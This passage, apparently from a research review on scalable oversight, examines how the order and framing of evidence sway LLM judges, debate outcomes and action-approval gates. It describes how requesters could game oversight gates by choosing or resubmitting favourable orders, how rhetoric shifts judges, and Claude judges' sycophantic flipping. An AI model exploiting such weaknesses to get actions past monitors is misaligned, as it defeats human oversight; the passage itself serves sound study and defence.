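| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with random order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But accuracy in random order should be close to the average of the first two columns, and for four judges it is lower than both. Compared with that average, PINE's gain is only 3 to 4 points across the nine judges. Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing and Qwen1.5-72B loses 7 points. PINE probably improves most of these judges, but by less than Wang and colleagues report.

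When Llama-3-70B answered questions from documents, PINE raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 points with 20. PINE took about twice as long as normal to compare two answers and about eight times as long to read 20 documents. It requires access to the model's internal computation, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. Anyone can average verdicts over several orders instead. With PINE, someone still has to decide which items have no meaningful order.

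An older method makes order irrelevant by blocking all attention between documents and giving them the same positions. With that method, Llama-3-8B chose correctly on 56.5% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 73.4% under PINE. Judges apparently need attention between the two answers to compare them well.

### Missing a fact or giving it the wrong weight

Some of the models that searched for documents missed the right one, while others opened it and still answered wrongly. The position of evidence can cause both errors even when the judge has the whole file.

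Liu and colleagues asked models to look up a random code in a list. With 300 entries and the request placed only after the list, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got just 45.6% right at the worst position. It got everything right when the request came both before and after the list. When the request comes only at the end, the causal mask prevents the model from using it while processing the entries. But repeating the question in this way barely changed the U-shaped relationship between position and accuracy when models answered questions from Wikipedia passages, so using a passage involves more than finding a matching string.

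Long-context tests that hide a fact in filler mostly measure retrieval, so a judge could get a perfect score and still give too much weight to the evidence it reads first. A capable model is unlikely to lose track of one of two short answers, so if its verdict changes when their order is swapped, the cause is probably an error of weighting. Retrieval may matter more for long files. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* found that models' position biases in reasoning came largely from retrieval.

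*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that can answer a question correctly may still choose the wrong option. In four families of models, a few small attention units copied whichever option they attended to, and persuasive text shifted their attention to a wrong one. The order of the options stayed fixed, so the study didn't test order effects, but position could conceivably redirect the same units.

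A tester can partly separate the two errors by asking the judge to report the relevant fact as well as give a verdict. If the judge reports Vera's signature correctly wherever it appears, but the verdict still changes with the signature's position, the error is more likely to be in weighting.

### How far the comparison with people goes

People who study a list of words and recall them in any order also tend to remember the beginning and the end best. Psychologists call this the *serial-position effect*. Salvatore and colleagues argue that people and models both adapt to what they have to remember. Recent information is often needed again soon, so it helps to remember it well. Earlier theoretical work found that starting from the beginning can be the best strategy when every item matters equally.

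This similarity in purpose doesn't imply a similar mechanism. A person recalling a list can no longer see it, while a model still has every word in its input and, as Liu and colleagues point out, its attention can in principle reach any of them. A human overseer with the file open can look back at any part of it, much like the model, so experiments on memory for lists are a poor guide to the overseer's judgments.

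Forming an impression is closer to what a judge does. In a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, people read a list of adjectives describing a person, and the earlier adjectives influenced their impression more. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted this test for three language models, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one description began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones.

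When GPT-4o had to choose between two candidates, it picked the one whose good traits came first in 65.5% of cases and the one whose good traits came last in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each equally often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose. When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both the same score. But when the scores differed, all three models more often gave the higher score to the candidate whose good traits came last. Gemini scored that candidate higher in 59% of pairs and the other higher in 1.5%.

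One explanation for the human result is that early traits change how people interpret later ones. The causal mask makes something similar possible in a language model, since the numbers for a later adjective can include information from earlier ones but not the reverse. Yet the separate ratings showed recency, not the primacy this would suggest. The human result therefore doesn't reliably predict which end of the list a model will favour, even where people and models seem to process a description similarly.

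## Speaking order and framing in debates and one-sided advice

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the arrangement and nobody could object to it. A debate adds an opponent with a reason to object. Irving and colleagues hoped that an honest debater could expose whatever made a false answer look convincing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) put this hope in terms of game theory. In every Nash equilibrium of the debate (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own), both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. That would require honest debaters to be able to undo a misleading arrangement.

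### What an opponent can undo

If the removal firm's advocate tells the judge about the children on Vera's table and then immediately about the crack, Vera's advocate can reply by describing the bang from the van and then the glazier's view that one sharp blow caused the damage. The judge has then heard both groupings of the evidence. A similar reply works against a slanted heading or a fact buried in the middle of a long speech.

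The procedure sets other arrangements, since one side has to speak first, one has to speak last, and one answer has to be answer A. If the firm always speaks last, Vera's advocate can't respond to the firm's final grouping. The advocate can warn the judge about the order but can't change it.

The opponent also has to answer well. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read, while AI debaters quoted from the text. The judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of one-sided consultancies. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. An opponent largely removes that problem, but in 67% of the mistaken debates the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages, and in 26% that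 debater hadn't dealt properly with the other side's arguments.

### What balanced positions hide

In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The best-performing LLM judge was right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. Because the LLM judges had strong position biases, the researchers ran each judgment twice, with the debaters swapped the second time.

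Swapping the order keeps a preference for one position from distorting average accuracy, but the average doesn't show how often position decided the verdict. When a verdict flips with the order, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so a judge with 76% accuracy over both orders may have flipped on none of the questions or on as many as 48% of them. When Khan and colleagues looked at position bias separately, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as small as people's. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when the swap reversed its verdict, but in some of these cases its confidence stayed above 98%.

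Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Position bias was often larger in debate than when the judge heard one consultant or answered alone. Using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy compared with assigning positions at random, so they conclude that random assignment is enough.

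That conclusion is sound for comparing the average accuracy of different methods, but it is less reassuring for an overseer who acts on a single verdict, because the random draw may have decided that verdict. Kenton and colleagues also generated a new debate for the reverse order, so the wording changed along with the positions. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how often reversing the order would flip the verdict on a fixed set of arguments.

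### Simultaneous and sequential speeches

In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write each round without seeing what the other is writing. In a *sequential* debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before writing, and so can rebut the first debater's final argument without facing a reply.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between the two formats. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also found none in a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

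Kenton and colleagues take their result to mean that the second debater's potential advantage is unimportant, but average accuracy is a poor test of that. If the true side speaks second in half of the debates, the last word helps it in those and hurts it in the others. Suppose a judge without position bias would choose the true side 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and speaking last multiplies a side's odds by 1.65. The judge is then right 83% of the time when the true side speaks last and 65% when it speaks first. Speaking order changes accuracy by 18 points, yet the average falls only one point, to 74%. To detect the effect, experimenters would have to report accuracy separately for each order.

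Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge still reads the speeches in some order. In the transcripts that Kenton and colleagues showed their judges, one debater's speech always appeared above the other's. But the effect of order is easier to test in simultaneous debates. An experimenter can swap the two speeches within a round and both still make sense, because neither answers the other. In a sequential debate, the second speech replies to the first, so for a fair test the experimenter has to rerun the debate with the roles exchanged, which also changes the words.

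### Four detective stories

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an experiment in which people judged debates about four short detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, argued its case, and then gave a rebuttal. The 369 participants hadn't read the stories. Each read one debate and chose a side, and earned a small bonus if that side had accused the culprit.

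The researchers produced one plain debate per story, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four rhetorical techniques. With two versions for each side, this made 68 debates. The table shows how many percentage points each technique moved judgments towards the side that used it.

| Technique | What changed | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A cue put one interpretation first, and the rebuttal returned to it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
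| Verbosity | The side gave an extra reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Jargon | Legal or technical terms replaced plain ones | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacies | The side used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| All four combined | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

Only the combined shift is statistically significant, and it doesn't measure arrangement. Jargon and fallacies change the wording or the reasoning. Verbosity adds evidence, because a judge who hasn't read the story learns new facts from the extra reason. Anchoring comes closest to pure arrangement, but it adds a sentence that draws attention to the favoured interpretation.

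When Liu and colleagues added a technique to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged to keep the comparison clean. This also removed the remedy that debate is supposed to provide, because no opponent could point out that the jargon added nothing or that the choice was a false one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered rhetoric, and a live opponent might have reduced it.

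Participants chose the first speaker in 67% of the debates in which the first speaker used a technique, and in 50% of those in which the second speaker did. The 8.6-point figure is half of that gap. But participants also chose the first speaker in 71% of the plain debates. Compared with the plain debates, the techniques helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so this pattern could be due to chance.

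Six LLMs judged the debates before any human did. A rewritten debate passed if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed in the other direction. The researchers regenerated the debates that failed. This screening probably makes the effect larger than a first attempt at the same rhetoric would produce. A determined organizer could do something similar, using models as stand-ins for the human judge.

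Spotting the technique didn't make people better judges. The 30% who correctly identified which side had used a technique were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% compared with 63%), but they were about as accurate (52% compared with 51%).

### The first speaker or the easier story

Speaking order had the largest effect in the study, though it wasn't one of the four techniques. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Participants thus favored the side they heard first (primacy), whereas mock jurors have more often favored what they heard last (recency).

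Human judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing, even though each debate contained arguments for the truth. They found these debates close calls, and position affects LLM judges most in close calls. Order might matter much less in debates like those of Khan and colleagues, where human judges were usually right.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the speaking order never changed within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which Liu and colleagues describe as balanced. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and the difference could come from the stories. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) treats the 369 people as independent evidence about order, when there were only four stories. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it at random,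 there would be a one in six chance that the true side spoke first in both of the stories on which people did best.

The materials allow two rough checks on how hard the stories were. The first uses reader votes from the website that published the stories. The table gives the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes against the two suspects in the debate. The second check is the number of LLM judges that got the plain debate right. The accuracy figures come from the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

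| Story | True side spoke | Participants who were right | Website votes for the culprit | LLM judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

On both checks, the two stories in which the true side spoke second look no harder than the other two, which makes a real advantage for the first speaker more plausible. But the website's readers saw the whole story and considered more suspects, and the LLM judges read the debates in the same fixed order, so the judges' position biases may have affected the result.

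The written explanations suggest that the content of the stories mattered too. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the two stories where the true side spoke second. The true side may have had better material in the debates where it spoke first. The 22-point difference is a good reason to run each story in both orders, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of speaking first.

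### Legal disputes with the parties reversed

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reversed the order of the two sides within each case. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 LLM judges (some of them the same model with more or less reasoning) decided who should win. When Suttle and Lillis extended the study, they added a follow-up experiment that reran the trials in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had argued opposite sides, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

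The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis compare this with how consistently each judge decided the cases when it saw no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave its most common verdict on a case 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of trials. The figure would be 15% (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) if every case had the same 92% rate, because either run could be the unusual one, and 8% if all the variation came from a few evenly split cases. The third column below gives this range for seven of the judges.

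| Judge | Winner changed on reversal | Expected disagreement between two runs without arguments | Trials won by the party shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 8–15% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 3–6% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24% | 12–21% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12–21% | 35% |
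| Magistral Small | 38% | 29–41% | 41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% | 51% |

Chance could explain all of Gemini's changes, but probably not those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Mistral Small. For 15 of the 20 judges, the rate of change is above the range, though often by only a few points. The comparison is imperfect because it isn't a true repeat baseline, and a judge may be more or less consistent when weighing two opposing arguments.

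GPT-5-nano had a high flip rate but almost no net position bias. The party shown first won 51% of the model's trials, yet reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in more than half of them.

The choice of advocates may have limited the effect of speaking order. Suttle and Lillis chose GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 because they differed most in persuasiveness, so order was less likely to decide the outcome. Two equally persuasive advocates might produce more changes. But they also selected cases that had divided experienced judges, so changes would probably be rarer in ordinary disputes. The cases have no agreed answer, so the results don't show which order led to better decisions.

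### When an independent critic helps

Hearing an opponent still helps judges despite order effects. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that such results mostly show the advantage of hearing both sides over hearing one side that is wrong half of the time. When the judge and debaters had the same information, Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage for debate over a judge who answered alone.

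*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used a tougher comparison. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic also assessed the solution and was free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct.

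The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic improved this score in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models:

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
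| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. On the logic puzzles, a one-sided explanation had led judges to see the puzzle in the proposer's terms and miss the proposer's mistakes. The critic gave them a different rule to consider or a detail that didn't fit. Irving and colleagues hoped for this kind of correction, and here it corrected the effect of framing.

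The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. When the gpt-oss judge heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, that share fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarized the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that adding a critic can make a weak judge less careful.

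In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Speaking last may therefore matter little on tasks where the judge can check the answer. This may not hold for debates about a story or a legal dispute, where the judge has fewer ways to check.

### Advice from one side

In one-sided advice, no opponent arranges the evidence differently. Kenton and colleagues also tested *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, as it would in normal use. Judges found the AI about equally convincing when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When a second AI argued against the first, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but a little worse at accepting right ones.

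A judge can try to make up for the missing opponent by asking questions, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds of questions made LLM judges more accurate in consultancy. But in tests by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, questioning made GPT-4o-mini easier to mislead. Arguing for the truth gave an AI less of an advantage when the judge could question it than when the judge only read its argument.

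In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied one-sided advice with 192 people, using difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two answers to each question, talked to a language model, then chose again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was correct on exactly three of every four questions.

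People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, still below the model's own 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong. This result is encouraging because the purpose of oversight is to catch those errors, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

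In a second study, people read an AI's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute such results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An overseer who starts from the AI's conclusion may become more confident in a mistake after seeing further evidence, even when free to choose what to read.

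### Judging before or after seeing the advice

One response is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that lists delaying the AI's prediction among the proposed remedies for confirmation bias. Their own experiment doesn't test the idea, because all the participants answered first. But the participants still moved a long way towards the model's answer, so answering first doesn't guarantee independence. Giving a provisional verdict didn't protect mock jurors from order effects either.

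Suttle and Lillis provide a related comparison for LLM judges. Each judge first decided a legal case without hearing any arguments. It then received an argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or in a conversation that included its earlier verdict. These are the shares of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument after its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
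| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

Seeing their earlier verdict made GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-reasoner harder to persuade, as one would expect, but it made the Claude models much easier to persuade. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, because a model that sees its earlier verdict receives the argument as a user's objection to what it has just said. Asking an LLM judge to commit to a verdict first could therefore protect its judgment or undermine it, depending on the model.

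For human reviewers, the value of a first judgment also depends on how much they know. Suppose that a reviewer is right 55% of the time and the AI 75%, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is wrong 29% of the time, only slightly more than its usual 25%. The reviewer's disagreement is then weak evidence of an AI error, and the AI's answer is still more likely to be right. If the reviewer were right 80% of the time, the AI would be wrong in 57% of disagreements, and the first judgment would be well worth recording. Scalable oversight mostly concerns the first kind of reviewer, who knows less than the system they review.

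## What makes verdicts less dependent on arrangement

The usual remedy for order effects in an LLM judge is to call it twice, once with the two answers in each order, then keep the verdict if both runs agree and record a tie if they don't. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, the combined result doesn't depend on the original order of the answers. Whether the result is also more accurate depends mostly on how ties are scored.

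### Judging both orders

In April 2026, Soumik's *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, which also compared markdown with plain prose, tested this on five judges. It used 400 ordinary pairs of chat answers and 200 adversarial pairs, in which one answer was clearly better and the other had superficially attractive features. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

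| Judge | Ordinary, one order | Ordinary, both orders | Adversarial, one order | Adversarial, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

On the ordinary pairs, only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 4.7 points was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the 20 combinations of judge and method in the study. On the adversarial pairs, every judge did worse. Soumik's text gives the losses as 3 to 13 points, but those in the table range from 1.5 to 11.1. Three of the losses remain significant after correction.

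The scoring explains most of this. Every adversarial pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. Judging both orders can turn a right verdict into a tie but can't correct a wrong one. On ordinary pairs, a tie is correct whenever the human label is a tie.

Breaking the ties with a coin doesn't help either. Suppose a judge that always picks a winner is right with probability *p* in one order and *r* in the other. Two independent runs agree on the right answer with probability *pr*, and they disagree with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*). If a coin settles the disagreements, overall accuracy is

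*pr* + ½[*p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)] = (*p* + *r*)/2

That is exactly the accuracy of one run in a random order. The second call therefore only shows which verdicts depend on the order, and the benefit comes from what the reviewer does with that information. It is useful to know, because the small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested did no better than chance on the pairs that flipped.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, analysed how position dependence pushes votes towards ties when each order gets the same number of votes. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time on average show the problem:

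| | Right 70% of the time in both orders | Right 100% of the time in one order and 40% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree on the right answer | 49% | 40% |
| Two runs agree on the wrong answer | 9% | 0% |
| Tie | 42% | 60% |

The judge that depends on position gets fewer verdicts right but none wrong, so it is the better choice if a wrong verdict is more than twice as bad as an undecided case. In experiments with Qwen3.6-27B, Feng and colleagues removed the randomness from the model's answers, which made it more consistent when they repeated a prompt but produced more ties. Breaking ties with a coin flip instead of leaving them undecided changed the estimated effect on accuracy by 9.84 points. An accuracy figure for swapped judgments therefore means little unless it comes with the rule for handling ties.

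A better prompt did more for accuracy than swapping the order. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria before the verdict, again in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on ordinary pairs rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. Its verdicts also stayed the same more often when the order was swapped, so ties fell from 32.8% with the plain swap to 12.5%. On the adversarial pairs, asking for reasoning in a single call, without a swap, raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

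### Averaging over many orders

With a case file whose order is arbitrary, a tester can sample some of the orders and average the probabilities that the judge gives. Chlon and colleagues worked out in 2025 what this gains. They score a forecast by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Let *b* be the Bayesian forecast, *q*ₒ the judge's forecast under order *o*, and *q̄* the average of those forecasts. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, is the expected extra log loss from using the judge's forecast instead of the Bayesian one. Then

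average of KL(*b* ‖ *q*ₒ) over the orders = KL(*b* ‖ *q̄*) + *J*, where *J* ≥ 0

The quantity *J* is the expected extra log loss from using one random order instead of averaging the forecasts across orders. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in another. The log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357, so *J* is 0.042. Because of the logarithm's shape, the averaged forecast's loss is never higher than the average loss across orders, whether the judge is good or bad. However, the best single order can still have a lower loss than the averaged forecast, as the first order does here.

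Chlon and colleagues averaged models' forecasts over different orders of the evidence for 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 passages. Averaging reduced the log loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. The averaged forecast therefore gave the right text roughly 11% more probability per token than a typical single order did for Qwen, and roughly 1% more for Llama. The researchers don't report whether averaging also produced more right answers.

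In a related test, Chlon and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in front of 1,200 exam questions and found that averaging over orders barely changed accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 69.9% of questions in a typical order and on 70.1% after averaging over 16 orders, a difference that chance could explain. The averaged forecast got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order tried. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, however, the majority verdict over five orders was slightly more accurate than a single reading.

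Voting, too, helps less when the voters share their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the failure of its juries of LLM judges to this. In its statistical model, the majority vote of three voters who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 71% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. One judge that reads the same file in three orders brings the same misunderstandings of the content to each reading, so its errors are probably correlated too.

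Averaging can also give a misleading comparison between groups. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Shuffling spreads this effect evenly, so with enough batches the best proposal gets the highest acceptance rate.

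Comparing the average acceptance rates of two groups is harder, because acceptance doesn't rise in a straight line with quality. Suppose a proposal's quality is the log-odds that the judge accepts it. Two proposals of quality 1 each have a 73% chance of acceptance. Proposals of quality −1 and 3 have the same average quality, but their chances are 27% and 95%, which average 61%. More batches would make a reviewer more certain of this 12-point gap but wouldn't remove it. Li and Ding recommend estimating quality from a statistical model of the individual verdicts. That is right for comparing average quality on the log-odds scale, but a reviewer who wants to know how many proposals get accepted can use the plain averages.

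The choice of orders can make averaging more efficient. Four items have 24 possible orders, but these four are enough to put every item in every position once, and directly after every other item once:

| Batch | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B D C |
| 2 | B C A D |
| 3 | C D B A |
| 4 | D A C B |

This is a *Williams square*, an old design from experimental statistics. Li and Ding show that it can improve the choice of the best item when several are close in quality, without extra calls. Exact balance may not matter much. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, ten balanced orders of the options on a grading form did about as well as ten random ones in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The balanced orders agreed with human scores detectably better than a fixed order did in 8 of the 12, mostly with the judges that had the strongest position bias.

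### Random orders that the evaluator controls

Averaging protects against an unlucky order, but a requester who can choose the orders, or resubmit until a good one comes up, could still influence the result. Bounite and Iklassov prevent this in gates that approve or block an agent's actions. Their gate computes three shuffles of the evidence from the request's content and a secret key, so the order in which the requester submitted the evidence doesn't affect them. The judge reads all three versions. If its verdicts agree, the gate follows them. Otherwise it sends the case to a human or refuses the action.

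The gate has to keep the same key, because if it drew new orders for each submission, a requester could resubmit until three favourable ones came up. In a live test with Llama-3.1-8B, the order of submission changed the decision on 41 of 98 proposed actions when the judge read the file directly, and on none when the gate shuffled it first. A requester who can edit the content could still get new shuffles by making trivial changes.

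Bounite and Iklassov compared two separate evaluations of each case to see how much the decisions depended on which orders the evaluator drew. A contradiction means both evaluations reached a decision and the decisions differed.

| Judge | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions, majority of three | Contradictions, all three agree | Undecided, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
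| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% | 1% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% | 2% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% | 1% | 65% |

Requiring a judge to reach the same verdict in all three orders cut contradictions from 3–47% of cases to 0–2%, but left 5–65% of cases undecided. With five orders, two of the weaker judges left 80% undecided. Using a simple majority instead avoids most of these abstentions. For the three most stable judges, it keeps contradictions at 2–5% and leaves at most 1% of cases undecided.

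The fall in contradictions is weak evidence that a judge depends less on order, because even a judge that tossed a coin between "allow" and "block" would show one. Two single tosses differ half the time. Two sets of three contradict each other only if one is all "allow" and the other all "block", which happens in 2 × (1/8) × (1/8), or about 3%, of cases. The coin-tossing judge would leave 75% of cases undecided, so the abstention rate is the better measure of how much a judge depends on order.

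Requiring agreement across orders still helps against a requester who searches for a favourable order. If a judge allows a harmful action in one random order out of five, a requester who can try several orders will probably succeed. If the evaluator instead draws three orders at random, the chance that the judge allows the action in all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But this doesn't stop a harmful action that the judge allows in every order. The 98 cases have no reference answers, so the experiment shows that the gate became more consistent, but not whether it became more accurate.

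Position-invariant inference, which keeps the order of the evidence from affecting the model's computation, would avoid both the repeated calls and the abstentions, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Why sorting is not enough

Sorting the evidence by a fixed rule also prevents the requester from choosing the order, and it needs only one call to the judge. If the judge's answers contain no randomness, it will then give the same verdict on the same evidence every time. But any bias towards a position will also favour the same kind of evidence every time.

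If a gate sorted Vera's case file alphabetically by witness, the driver's facts would come first, then the neighbour's, then Vera's. The last line would be the glazier's opinion that one sharp blow had caused the crack. A judge with a recency bias would lean towards Vera, and repeating the run in the same order would only produce the same verdict.

In Bounite and Iklassov's experiment, the verdict in the standard order differed from the majority verdict over random orders in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the judge. In their agent tests, sorting the tools by name helped the attacker. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 48.2% of the time with the sorted list, 29.5% with the reverse-sorted list, and 38.1% on average over twelve random shuffles. Testing with only one of the two sorted lists would therefore have given repeatable results that were 10 points above or 9 points below that average.

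### Deciding from a frozen record

Another idea is to separate reading the evidence from deciding. One call extracts the relevant evidence into a record without choosing a winner, and a second call decides from that record alone. An auditor can then see everything the deciding judge saw. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, August 2026) tested this with two judges on 1,500 pairs of answers from three collections with human preferences. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

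| Procedure | Calls | Agreement with humans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with humans, GPT-5 | Verdict changed with the order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict changed with the order, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| List evidence, then decide, in one call | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
| Decide from a frozen record of both answers | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
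| Decide from separate frozen records of each answer | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

Asking for evidence did no harm while the judge could still see the answers. Removing the answers lowered agreement by 4 to 6 points and made the verdict depend more on the order. It also used more computation, because Claude wrote over three times as much text as in an ordinary comparison.

Singh suggests that the record leaves out distinctions that the second call can't recover. That seems likely, since a summary always selects and rewords evidence as well as arranging it. But the experiment changed several things at once and had no baseline from repeated runs of the same order. Each order produced a newly written record, so some of the extra inconsistency could come from chance differences in wording. The human labels are also preferences, which aren't always correct.

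It makes sense to present a record alongside the source. The ledger with a weighting rule made two Qwen models use track records more, and the models received it together with the original file.

### Procedures for human judges

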